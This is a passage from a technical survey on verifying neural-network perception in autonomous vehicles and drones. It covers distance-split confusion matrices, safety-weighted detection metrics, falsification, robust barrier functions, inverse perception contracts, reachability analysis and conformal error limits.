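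A car limited to one cell per step also has a 67 percent chance of stopping under the original matrix, because only its last observation counts. Badithela and colleagues find that a faster car is generally less likely to stop for the pedestrian, because it has fewer chances to recover from an error.

They also question the common advice to maximise recall for safety. Higher recall usually means lower precision, the share of reported pedestrians that are real. In their matrices, a slow car whose detector has 90 percent recall and 80 percent precision fails to stop for 10 percent of pedestrians and stops needlessly for 11 percent of other objects. With 99 percent recall and 60 percent precision, those figures are 1 and 33 percent. No setting satisfies both requirements, so developers must decide how many needless stops they will accept for each missed stop. Uber faced the same choice when it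 suppressed emergency braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

### Splitting the matrix by distance

A detector usually finds a nearby pedestrian more easily than a distant one, and a single matrix averages over both. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians: 20 within 10 metres, 20 between 10 and 20 metres, and 60 further away. A car has to detect a pedestrian once between 10 and 20 metres away to slow down, and once within 10 metres to stop.

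| | Within 10 m | 10 to 20 m | Beyond 20 m | Recall | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 60 | 50% | 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% |
| Detector B | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 40 of 60 | 60% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |

Detector B has the higher recall, but the car is much more likely to stop with detector A. A calculation based on overall recall would give a stopping probability of only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent for A and 36 percent for B, which ranks them in the wrong order.

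*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) therefore uses a separate matrix for each 10-metre band up to 100 metres. It also changes what the matrix counts. If five people are waiting at a crossing and the detector finds one of them, the car stops, so the four misses don't matter. The planner needs the truth value of the statement "there is a pedestrian", so the paper's second kind of matrix, called proposition-labelled, has one row and one column for each combination of such statements. With pedestrians and other objects, there are four combinations: only pedestrians, only other objects, both, or neither.

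They tested YOLOv3, an object detector trained on everyday photographs, on images from the front camera in 85 street scenes of the nuScenes data set. These are their results for pedestrians within 10 metres, with percentages added:

| What they count | Total | Pedestrian reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pedestrians | 152 | 31 | 20% |
| Frames with pedestrians only | 81 | 22 | 27% |
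| Frames with pedestrians and other objects | 20 | 5 | 25% |

In the last row, YOLOv3 never reported both kinds of object in the same frame, so its output was not completely correct for any of the 20 frames. In five of them it still reported a pedestrian, which is enough to make the car brake.

Badithela and colleagues then used each kind of matrix to compute the probability that the car meets its requirements. Splitting the ordinary matrix by distance about doubled this probability for slow cars. Counting statements instead of individual objects raised it further. The probability was still only around 20 percent for a car limited to one cell per step. The researchers attribute this partly to the detector, YOLOv3, which uses a single camera and was not trained on this data set. The probability was close to 1 with randomly generated matrices in which the detector finds more than 99 percent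 of pedestrians.

The researchers describe the finer matrices as less conservative, meaning that they give higher probabilities, though these are not necessarily more accurate. Finding out which matrix predicts best would require comparing the predictions with real outcomes, and the researchers had not yet run the hardware tests they planned for this. Badithela (2024), in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to state-of-the-art detectors on nuScenes and again reported less conservative guarantees.

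The published matrices also omit false alarms on an empty road, because the researchers ignored any detection that had no matching label. YOLOv3 therefore appears to be right in all 2,722 frames with nothing nearby, and a car modelled with this matrix never stops for a pedestrian who isn't there.

The method would not have predicted the failure in Tempe either. It assumes that the pedestrian stands still, that the car knows where the crossing is, and that each frame gives an independent result. Tracking objects across frames is left for future work. An engineer could add a tracker to the Markov chain by including the previous class and the stored positions in the state, but would then need data on how classes change from frame to frame.

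In this method, only the choice of distance bands and statements depends on the planner, so the rest of the work on the detector can still be done separately. Such a matrix can be checked against Incer and colleagues' contract for the car at the crossing, which set a minimum detection rate for each distance.

### Weighting errors by danger

Developers who only want to compare detectors can take the simpler approach of giving dangerous misses more weight. The usual benchmark score, average precision, gives a pedestrian at the kerb the same weight as one on the far side of a park. As *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) explains, a detector assigns each box a confidence, and the user chooses a threshold above which a box counts as a detection. Average precision combines results over many thresholds, but a car uses only one at a time.

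*Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) uses an image of four vehicles to illustrate the problem. A detector that finds two of them has a recall of 50 percent, whether it misses the two furthest away or the two that the car is about to hit. The paper proposes ranking objects by collision risk and computing recall separately for each rank. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) cites several measures of this kind, three of them from studies specifically about pedestrians or people.

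Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues combine the considerations in a single number, which also takes account of how long the detector needs to notice an object. In four simulated scenarios from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which other researchers were already citing in 2023, recall and the safety score compare as follows:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
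|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Safety score | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Recall and the safety score nearly agree in the first three scenarios. In the fourth, the safety score is much higher than recall, and the scenario ranks above the first on safety despite its lower recall. Volk and colleagues add that a good score does not guarantee that the whole car is safe.

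These measures estimate danger from the scene, not from what a particular car would do. A more direct test is to run the car's planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far apart the two planned paths are. If the detector misses someone behind a fence, both paths are the same and the error scores zero. If it misses someone stepping off the kerb, the paths differ because only the one planned with the true objects includes braking.

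The planner's own faults then affect the score. A planner that ignores pedestrians away from crossings plans the same path whether or not the detector finds them, so the test counts these misses as harmless. Measures based on the scene avoid this problem. Developers could use both kinds of measure and investigate any error that the two rate differently.

An engineer needs a model of the car, such as the one Badithela and colleagues use, to decide whether a score of 0.58 is enough, so none of these scores is a specification.

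### Requirements on consecutive frames

The methods so far need labelled images, but engineers can find likely errors without labels by looking for detector outputs that contradict each other. If the detector reports a pedestrian in one frame, nobody in the next, and a pedestrian in the same place in the third, at least one report is probably wrong.

Dokhanchi and co-authors (2018) introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) to express requirements on a stream of detections. It adds classes, confidence values and time to temporal logic. A requirement in this style might be:

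at every frame t, for every object o: if class(o, t) = pedestrian with confidence above 0.7, then class(o, t+i) = pedestrian with confidence above 0.5, for i = 1 to 5

A program can check this on any recording without anyone labeling the frames. An hour of video at ten frames per second provides 36,000 frames to check.

A similar requirement could allow an object to change class at most once in two seconds. In Tempe, the system changed the pedestrian's class at 5.2 and again at 4.2 seconds before impact. The second change would have violated the requirement when the car was about 80 metres away, far enough to slow down gently. Whether this would make a good alarm depends on how often harmless objects change class, since a car that slowed for every change might make little progress.

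The requirement also assumes that engineers can tell which detections belong to the same object. At 5.2 seconds, Uber's system treated the pedestrian as a new object. If every change of class creates a new object, no object ever changes class, so the detector satisfies the requirement. Engineers can avoid this by matching positions. At ten frames a second, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres between frames, so they could require that every detected object be followed by one within half a metre in the next frame. Writing that requirement takes a language that can describe positions as well as times, such as those in *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*.

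Like robustness to small changes in an image, consistency does not require correct answers, so a detector that steadily reports a pedestrian as a lamp post passes the check. To require that the detector find a particular person, users have to mark that person in the recording, and Badithela and colleagues object that they must do so for every scenario. Consistency checks are therefore best for finding suspicious stretches in large amounts of unlabelled video for people to examine.

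### Specifying only the whole car

All this effort may be misplaced, because a wrong label doesn't itself hurt anyone, and people want the car not to hit them. Seshia and colleagues argue that formally specifying a learned component may be unnecessary, because a requirement on the whole car, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object, is easy to state without referring to the network. Such a requirement also covers faults between components. If nobody had thought to require stable classes, Uber's classifier could have met its specification, and the car would still have hit the pedestrian. Testing whether the whole car keeps its distance doesn't depend on anyone having thought to require stable classes.

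Failures are rare, so random simulations seldom find them. Engineers can instead search for them using a method called falsification. A program varies the pedestrian's starting point, her speed and the lighting, measures how close the car comes to hitting her in each run, and uses the results to move towards settings that bring the car closer to her.

Rendering images and running a large network is slow, so Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2019) use a rough model of the detector to decide which situations to examine. They first replace the detector with one that is always right and then with one that is always wrong. If the car is safe with both, the detector doesn't matter in that situation. Better detection would not help where the car crashes with both, so only the remaining situations depend on the detector.

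For example, suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 15 metres to stop. A pedestrian steps into the lane and leaves it after 3 seconds. If she is closer than 15 metres, braking cannot prevent a collision, even with a perfect detector. If she is more than 45 metres away, she leaves the lane before the car arrives, even if it never brakes. The search can therefore concentrate on distances between 15 and 45 metres, varying clothing, light and background until the real network makes a mistake. It then runs the full simulation to find out whether the mistake leads to a crash or is corrected in later frames.

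VerifAI is a toolkit for this kind of search. Engineers describe a range of scenes in the language Scenic, and the toolkit picks scenes from that range and runs them in a simulator. Mitra and colleagues list applications to cars, taxiing aircraft, drones and indoor robots, and classify the guarantees as statistical.

A search of this kind might have found the fault in Uber's system if someone had included a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing. Road tests had not led Uber to correct the fault, although its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The simulated detector would also have needed to make realistic mistakes in a realistic order. If it had always recognised the pedestrian, her class would never have changed and the system would have kept her earlier positions.

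Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. According to the NTSB, Volvo simulated the crash with the built-in braking active, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. But the simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they don't show whether the braking would have worked as well with the car's real sensors that night.

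Requirements for the whole car can also contain mistakes. In the 2023 paper by Badithela and colleagues, the printed formula for stopping applies only when the car is in the cell before the crossing. A car moving two cells per step can jump over that cell and satisfy the formula without stopping. The 2021 version avoids this by also covering all later cells. This mistake is much easier to find and correct than an error in a definition of "pedestrian", which supports writing requirements for the whole car.

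### Networks that output no estimate

End-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into a planned path or steering commands, raises a more radical objection. Such a network need not output a class or a distance, so a perception contract has no estimate z to compare with the truth.

Its developers can also argue that the missing interface is an advantage, because a list of boxes and classes leaves out much of what the camera sees. About a second before the crash in Tempe, the pedestrian looked over her shoulder towards the car. A glance like that might help to predict what a person will do next, but a planner that receives only "bicycle, 20 metres ahead" can't use it. A network that assigns no classes also avoids the error of discarding an object's history when its class changes.

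Engineers can train such a network to report pedestrians as an additional output, or train a second network to detect them from the first one's internal values, as Cheng and colleagues did for bends in the road. They can test these reports like those of any detector. But the planned path might not depend on the reports. The car may fail to slow down for a pedestrian the network reported correctly, or slow down for one it didn't report. Engineers can find such disagreements by comparing the reports with the planned path, but they can base a proof about the controller on the reports only if the controller uses them.

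### Diagnosis, unit tests and reuse

Engineers who write a specification only for the whole car learn from a simulated collision that something went wrong, but not which part to repair. Seshia and colleagues suggest using counterfactual reasoning to find that part. One way is to replace the detector's output with the correct output and rerun the simulation. If the car no longer crashes, the detector was responsible.

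For the Tempe crash, this test might implicate both the classifier and the path predictor. With correct and stable classes, the system would have kept the pedestrian's earlier positions and might have predicted her path. It might also have predicted her path with the same wrong classes if it had kept her positions whenever the class changed. Either repair could have prevented the crash, so the simulations do not settle which component was at fault. A specification would settle this by requiring either the classifier to keep its classes stable or the path predictor to cope with changes. Engineers cannot run this test on an end-to-end network, which has no intermediate output to replace.

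Unit tests on single labelled images also become harder without a requirement on the detector. To judge whether the detector's output for one photograph is acceptable, an engineer has to simulate the drive before and after the photograph. For an end-to-end network, the engineer can compare the planned path with the one a human driver took, but a good driver could have chosen many others. Seshia and colleagues accept that a specification helps to test a learned component. They suggest that it need not be exact, and that a program could infer a "likely specification" from the component's behaviour. However, a specification inferred from a faulty detector may include the detector's faults.

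The third loss is reuse. Suppose a manufacturer moves its detector to a heavier car that brakes at 6 instead of 7 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance grows from about 29 to 33 metres, so the detector has to find pedestrians a little earlier. If the team has recorded its results by distance, it can look up how well the detector does at 33 metres without running it again. A team that tested only the complete car has to repeat the search for failures, because collisions that the old brakes just avoided may now happen. A team with an end-to-end network has to repeat the search too, and may also need to retrain the network because its planned paths suited the old brakes.

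## Cruise control and drones: controllers designed for a stated error

The lane tracker and the taxiing aircraft already had controllers, and researchers worked out which errors those controllers tolerate. Engineers can also start from a limit on the estimation error and design a controller that is safe for any error within it, as they would using a conventional sensor's datasheet. This is more complicated for a neural network that uses camera images, because its error depends on where the vehicle is, and the controller determines where the vehicle goes.

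### Staying close to the training data

In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), Dean, Matni and colleagues solve this problem for a linear plant, whose next state is a weighted sum of its present state, the command and a disturbance. They assume engineers know the weights but have no formula for the images. A learned map, such as a neural network, turns each image into an estimate of part of the state, usually the position.

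Their main assumption is smoothness. As the vehicle moves away from a position with a training image, the error may grow only gradually:

error ≤ R₀ + S·D

Here D is the distance to the nearest training position, R₀ is the largest error on the training images, and S is the fastest rate at which the error can grow. The inequality has to hold only up to some distance r. The controller provides another inequality:

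D ≤ D₀ + φ·(largest error)

D₀ is how far the vehicle gets from the training positions if every estimate is perfect. The sensitivity φ is the largest extra deviation, in metres, that a sequence of errors of up to one metre can cause.

The network is accurate as long as the vehicle stays near the training data, and the vehicle stays near the training data as long as the network is accurate. This is the same circle as in the landing study, and it closes in a similar way, because the deviation at each step depends only on earlier errors. By the main theorem, if

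φ ≤ (1 − D₀/r) / (S + R₀/r)

then the vehicle never gets further than r from the training data, and the error never exceeds

(R₀ + S·D₀) / (1 − S·φ)

(The paper prints D₀ without the factor S, but the derivation requires it.)

Suppose R₀ is 0.1 metres, S is 0.5, D₀ is 0.2 metres and r is 1 metre. The theorem then allows a sensitivity φ of up to 1.33. With φ = 1, the error stays below 0.4 metres and the vehicle stays within 0.6 metres of the training data. With φ = 2, neither has a limit, because an error of one metre can push the vehicle two metres further from the training data, where the error may be another metre larger.

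Engineers can lower φ by making the controller respond less to each estimate, but the vehicle then follows its route less closely. Dean and colleagues add the condition on φ as a constraint when they compute the controller, so an optimisation program finds the best compromise between the two.

They tested the method on dashboard-camera images from the driving simulator CARLA. The vehicle moved like a point that can accelerate in any direction, not like a car. A small convolutional network learned to estimate its position from about 30,000 images taken around one fixed route. They compared the robust controllers with the standard design from the separation principle, which uses a Kalman filter with a fixed gain. The standard controller drove the vehicle away from the training data until perception failed, whereas the robust controllers kept the vehicle close to that data. The standard design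 treats the estimation error as noise that doesn't depend on the vehicle's position, which is the assumption that Georgiou and Lindquist warned about.

The smoothness assumption is hard to meet with a camera. If a network mistakes the next lane's marking for the car's own, its error might jump by 3 metres between two positions 10 centimetres apart. S is then at least 30, and φ must be below 1/30. Engineers also have to estimate S from data. Dean and colleagues take many images around each training position, find the steepest growth in the error and add a margin. The margin depends on another smoothness constant, which they have to assume.

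The theorem also assumes that each state produces only one image, so it does not cover a vehicle that returns to a training position in different light. The authors expect many of their results to extend to disturbances that change the network's output by a limited amount, such as random pixel noise.

### A margin in the safety condition

Cars and drones are not linear. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend the approach to nonlinear plants. A barrier function B is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. With perfect perception, the controller keeps the system safe if it always chooses a command for which

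dB/dt ≥ −α·B(x)

where α is a positive constant. B may fall, but it has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

For example, a car approaching a stationary one might have to stay at least 5 metres away. If d is the gap and the command u is the car's speed, then B = d − 5 and the condition becomes u ≤ α·(d − 5). With α = 0.5 per second and a gap of 25 metres, the car may drive at up to 10 metres per second.

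Now suppose the controller has only an estimate d̂, which may be wrong by up to ε. It has to allow for the smallest possible gap, d̂ − ε, so the condition becomes u ≤ α·(d̂ − 5 − ε). With ε = 4 metres, the speed limit at an estimated gap of 25 metres falls from 10 to 8 metres per second.

For a general plant, Dean and colleagues evaluate the ordinary condition at the estimate x̂ and subtract a margin:

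dB/dt(x̂, u) − ε·(L₁ + L₂ + L₃·|u|) ≥ −α·B(x̂)

The constants measure how fast three quantities can change with the state. L₁ is for the change in B without any command, L₂ for the term α·B, and L₃ for the effect of a command on B. In the car example, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is α, which gives the same speed limit as before. The term with |u| is needed because an error in the estimate also makes the predicted effect of a command wrong, so a strong command can do more harm than a weak one. At each step, a solver finds the command that satisfies the condition and is closest to the one the driver or planner wanted.

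The same inequality also yields a requirement on the network. Let F(x) be the change in B without a command and G(x) the effect of one unit of command. A safe command always exists if the error limit at every safe state x is below

max{ |G(x)| / (2·L₃), (F(x) + α·B(x)) / (2·(L₁ + L₂)) }

The limit allows more error where commands have a strong effect on safety or where the system would stay safe without them. For one family of learning methods, part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training images, so halving that part takes four times as many. Engineers should therefore collect most images in states where the limit is low. A test set drawn from ordinary driving may contain very few of these states.

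Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, watched by a fixed camera. An estimator trained on 800 images supplied its position and tilt. The ordinary controller left the safe set, while the robust one, designed for errors up to 0.2, stayed inside. The largest error was 0.183 in the ordinary run and 0.201 in the robust one, so better estimates don't explain the difference. The robust run is evidence that the margin helps, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the error slightly exceeded the design limit and Dean and colleagues had estimated the constants L from sampled points.

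The theorem also assumes that each image determines the state, which rules out the white image caused by glare. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) uses a robust barrier function in a pipeline that combines estimation and control.

### Using crashes to find the errors that matter

Engineers may have no error limit to start from. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, build the limit and the controller together. They start with a simple model of perception, usually one that assumes no errors, and compute controller settings that are safe under it. The toolkit VerifAI then searches a realistic simulator for situations in which the controller fails. Their method clusters the states and estimates from these failures, fits an upper and a lower limit to the estimates in each cluster, and adds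 these limits to the model. It then computes new settings and repeats the search until it finds no more failures or cannot find settings that work.

In the lane-keeping study, the steering command is p₁·θ + p₂·d̂, where θ is the car's heading relative to the lane and d̂ is its estimated distance from the lane's centre. A compass and a map give the heading accurately, but the distance comes from a camera and software that finds the lane boundaries by conventional image processing. The car has to stay within a metre of the centre and get within 30 centimetres of it in 4 seconds.

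Without perception errors in the model, the program chose p₁ = −0.5 and p₂ = −0.8. After learning from 11 failed runs, it chose −3.93 and −0.63, and VerifAI found no further failures. With the old settings, a distance error of 20 centimetres makes a centred car turn until it points about 18 degrees away from the lane's direction, where the two terms cancel. With the new settings, the angle is about 2 degrees. Uniformly random simulations had not produced these rare failures, so an engineer with a random test set might have kept the old settings.

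The braking study uses a neural network that detects traffic cones in front of a broken-down car. Below p₁ metres, the controller uses the estimated distance to compute how hard to brake. Further away, it ignores the estimate and slows the car to p₂ metres per second. Another car follows and must not hit the braking car from behind, so the controller should not brake as early and as hard as possible.

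| Round | p₁ (m) | p₂ (m/s) | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 7.02 | the network places distant cones too close, and the car behind hits the braking car |
| 2 | not reported | not reported | a few, all with a broken-down car similar in colour to the cones |
| 3 | 16.5 | 7.6 | none |

From 7.6 metres per second, the car can stop within 16.5 metres by braking at about 1.75 metres per second squared, which is within its brakes' capacity. It therefore loses little by ignoring the less reliable estimates from further away.

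Ghosh and colleagues point out that a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. Their perception model also assumes no error in any state outside the clusters. This assumption is reasonable for states that were searched without finding a failure, but it provides no margin for error in the rest.

### Inverting a contract

All these methods settle the error limit before the car drives off. During the drive, the car knows its estimate z but not the true state x, so it cannot check z against the contract M(x). Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the relation:

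M⁻¹(z) = all states x for which z is in M(x)

If the network conforms to M, the true state is always in this set. Suppose that in fog a network's estimate of the distance to the car ahead is between 80 and 150 percent of the true distance. If it reports 30 metres, the true gap is between 20 and 37.5 metres, and a conservative controller brakes as if the gap were 20 metres.

The lane-keeping contracts contained only estimates that the controller could tolerate, so a car whose network conforms to one is already safe and needs no correction. Inverting a contract is useful when the network's errors are too large for the existing controller. M must then describe the errors the network actually makes, and the controller must change its behaviour to cope with them.

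### A drone that takes a second look

Sun and colleagues tested this idea on a real quadcopter in 2024. The drone had to land on a pad whose position it could estimate only with its camera, and turn off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres long, 10 wide and 5 high. The perception system was conventional software that located a printed marker on the pad, not a neural network. Most of the error came from timing, because the motion-capture system that supplied the drone's position was not synchronised with the camera. At one metre per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds shifts the pad's estimated position by 5 centimetres.

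A small neural network learned the inverse contract from 5,000 measurements with known pad positions. From the drone's state and the estimated position, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. Training penalises large ellipsoids and ellipsoids that miss the pad.

If the ellipsoid fits in the landing box, the drone lands at its centre. Otherwise, the drone flies towards the centre, stops at the ellipsoid's surface and measures again. It doesn't enter the ellipsoid because the pad could be anywhere inside. With the learned contract, the drone landed safely in all ten trials with randomly placed pads. It failed in nine of ten when the same program used a tiny fixed ellipsoid, which amounts to trusting every estimate.

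Ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Stronger evidence is that the learned ellipsoid missed the pad in only 0.19 percent of test measurements. Sun and colleagues also derive a theoretical limit on this rate, but one of its terms grows with the square root of the ratio of network parameters to measurements. That root is about 1.5 here, so the limit is unlikely to be informative.

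Increasing the camera's buffer from one image to five, which delays the images further, raised the share of misses to 11.05 percent. The landing program would not detect this, because the ellipsoids still look small enough. The program is also not guaranteed to ever land, since a new measurement may be no more accurate than the last.

### Cruise control in rain and fog

The cruise-control study by Miao and colleagues applies inversion to a car that follows another car and keeps its lane. In CARLA, a YOLO network detects the car ahead, LaneNet finds the lane, and a simulated depth camera helps convert their outputs into distances. The 54 test scenarios combine three roads, three steering rules and six kinds of weather (five with rain and fog, one clear). With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With the networks, it completed only the nine in clear weather and crashed or left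 its lane in the other 45.

To construct M⁻¹, they recorded 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates and used them to train a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Each new sample of the weights gives a slightly different answer, and together the answers represent the states that could have produced the estimate. The correction then passes the riskiest of these states, for example the one with the smallest gap, to the controller in place of the original estimate.

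Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car in its invariant under three conditions. The controller must be safe with perfect perception, the network must conform to M, and any command that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The last condition suits braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 20 metres also brakes hard enough for 30. It suits steering less well, because the set may contain positions on both sides of the lane. The riskiest position may then be near the left edge, and steering right would be wrong if the car is actually near the right edge.

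The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In these 33, the car took on average 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception, and never more than 5.2 percent longer. The car therefore did not stay safe by stopping or driving very slowly, which the researchers had excluded as a trivial solution.

Logs of the 12 remaining failures showed that the true state had been outside the computed set. On data from scenarios not used in training, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. At that rate, almost every drive includes some violations, most of them harmless, as in the landing study.

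The controller also affected the outcome. Of the 15 unsafe scenarios for each steering rule, the correction made all 15 safe with a simple geometric rule, 12 with a rule similar to the lane-keeping car's, and only 6 with a rule that steers towards a point further down the road. The roads, weather and perception networks were the same, so non-conformance alone does not explain the difference. A controller can lead the car to views where the computed set is more often wrong, or recover less well when the set is wrong. The published results don't show which happened.

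### Checking a controller against the worst errors

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) introduces RoVer-CoRe, a method for checking whether a finished controller is safe under errors within given limits. The method assumes that an opponent chooses the error at every moment, within those limits, to try to drive the system to failure. The program divides the states into a grid and works backwards from the end of the run, computing how close to failure the opponent can bring the system from each state. If this distance is positive, the controller keeps the system safe starting from that state, whatever errors occur within the limits.

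The method was already in use for disturbances such as wind, but it assumed that the controller sees the true state. Lin and colleagues fix the controller, write the estimate as the true state x plus an error e, and treat e as one more disturbance. For a simple controller, they can compute the worst error exactly. For a neural-network controller, they use a network verifier to bound the possible commands, and this bound is safe but more pessimistic.

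They applied it to Katz and colleagues' simulated taxiing aircraft, which must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. When the error limits cover up to 99.68 percent of the network's errors on test images, the aircraft is safe from its usual starting point. At 99.7 percent coverage, the original controller is unsafe, but the program found other controller settings that are safe.

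The guarantee does not cover the remaining 0.32 percent of errors. If the aircraft takes one image per second and errors are independent, about 6 percent of 20-second runs contain at least one such error. But the analysis assumes the worst permitted error at every moment, and real perception errors are usually far less harmful, so one larger error need not cause a failure.

Set-based tools also compute which states could lead to a collision, but they enclose them in simple shapes such as boxes, and the excess grows at each step, as it did for the rounded cells in the runway proofs. Lin and colleagues compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a widely used tool of this kind, on a rover with a neural-network controller and one obstacle. The position error was at most half a metre in each direction. A larger volume means that the tool declares fewer states safe:

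| Time horizon (s) | RoVer-CoRe (m²·rad) | NNV 2.0 (m²·rad) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

RoVer-CoRe took under half a minute on a graphics processor, while NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 CPU cores. A more precise setting of NNV was still twice as pessimistic as RoVer-CoRe at one second and became impractical beyond that. In a separate test, 10,000 random simulations from each starting state missed many unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found, because random errors rarely all push in the most harmful direction.

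RoVer-CoRe's grid limits it to small systems. At 100 points per variable, the grid has a million points for the rover's three variables and would have 10²⁴ for the racing drone's twelve. Lin and colleagues hope that learned approximations will help with larger systems.

### What a large error limit costs

A controller that tolerates larger errors is more cautious even when the estimates are right. The car that must stay 5 metres from an obstacle stops when the estimated gap is 5 + ε. With ε = 4 metres, it stops between 5 and 13 metres away. With ε = 20 metres, it may stop 45 metres away, and in traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Such caution can also be dangerous, as with the car behind in the braking study.

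A car can at least stop when it is in doubt, but a Segway cannot. Suppose its tilt x changes at the rate x + u, where u is the command, and must stay between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the controller needs a command of −1 or less, and at x = −1 it needs 1 or more. If the estimate is 0 and may be wrong by 1, both tilts are possible, and no command is safe for both. A controller that uses only the latest estimate then cannot guarantee safety, however an engineer tunes it. (Earlier estimates may help to rule out one of the tilts.)

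Dean and colleagues' barrier condition has no solution in such a case. Their controller can still issue a command because it allows a violation of the condition and is designed to keep the violation small, but the guarantee then no longer holds when it may matter most. Lin and colleagues note that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist if the error limit is large. They cite a 2025 method that needs no error limit fixed in advance and an extension that adapts during operation, but say that finding a suitable barrier function and ensuring that a safe command always exists remain difficult.

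Some of this caution is unavoidable if engineers know only how large the error can be. Dean and colleagues (2019) prove for a class of linear systems that whenever φ reaches 1/S, some error function that satisfies the smoothness assumption makes the system unstable. A less cautious controller would need more information about the errors, such as their direction, which mattered at the edge of the one-dimensional lane.

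Engineers can also have the system use extra energy for better estimates only when it needs them. Lin and colleagues model a lunar rover that navigates by camera at night. In the dark, its possible position error grows by 10 centimetres per second in each direction. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. RoVer-CoRe computes how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state. In simulation, the rover turned on its headlights only when it had to. It did so slightly earlier with a neural-network controller than with the controller the network had learned to imitate.

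## New environments: when a measured error limit stops holding

The calculation for the lunar rover assumed that the rover's possible position error grows by 10 centimetres per second in the dark. If dust on the lens doubles that rate, the rover turns on its headlights too late. Engineers usually find such a limit by measuring errors on images or test drives, so it applies to the conditions in which they collected the data. A distribution shift is a difference between those data and the data the vehicle encounters in use.

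### Shift from the environment and shift from the loop

The network makes different errors from the same positions when night falls, snow covers the lane markings, or the operator sends the car to another city. The error rate can also rise on the same road in the same light, because the car's own errors take it to positions that are rare in the test set.

Suppose engineers test a lane-keeping network on images from a careful human driver. In 95 percent of the images, the car is within 30 centimetres of the lane centre, and 1 percent of the estimates there are unacceptable. In the other 5 percent, the car is further out, and 20 percent of the estimates are unacceptable. The overall rate is about 2 percent. When the network's estimates steer the car, errors push it outwards, and it spends 30 percent of its time more than 30 centimetres from the centre. The overall rate is now

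0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%

The road and the network are the same as before, and so is the error rate at each distance. Engineers who can record the car's true position can use these error rates to find the cause of a shift. If the rate at each distance matches the test set and only the mix of distances has changed, the loop caused the shift. If the rate at some distance has risen, the environment has probably changed. Both can happen together, since bad light causes larger errors, which then take the car to less familiar positions.

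Engineers can account for the feedback loop by measuring errors separately for each region of states, as in the taxiing tables, or by recording data while the network's own estimates steer the car. Neither method can establish an error limit for snow if all the data come from summer.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives an error limit from held-out data. It makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it requires the measured errors and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could occur is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.

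Suppose engineers have 99 errors from a calibration set, which they keep separate from the training images, and want a limit that holds for the next error with 90 percent probability. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Together with the new error there are 100, and the new one is equally likely to be in any place in the order. With 90 percent probability it is among the 90 smallest, and then it does not exceed the limit. For N errors and a permitted failure rate α, the limit is the error in position

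⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

of the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration sets. A set of 99 errors may happen to contain unusually small ones, and its limit then holds less than 90 percent of the time. Across sets of this size, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

A safety proof needs limits that hold at every step of a drive. The errors within a drive are not exchangeable, because each depends on where the earlier ones took the car. Engineers can instead collect many drives and compute a limit for each step from the errors at that step. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at the individual steps. For 90 percent confidence over 50 steps, each step may fail with probability 0.1/50 = 0.002, so each limit needs 99.8 percent confidence, which takes at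 least 499 drives. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. With exactly 499, it gives position 499, which is the largest error, so one odd drive can determine the limit.

Engineers need far less data if they treat each drive as a single observation and record only its largest error. With 90 percent probability, no error on the next drive will exceed the 90th smallest of 99 such values. But the errors on one difficult stretch of road then determine the limit for the rest of the drive too.

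### A separate limit for each region

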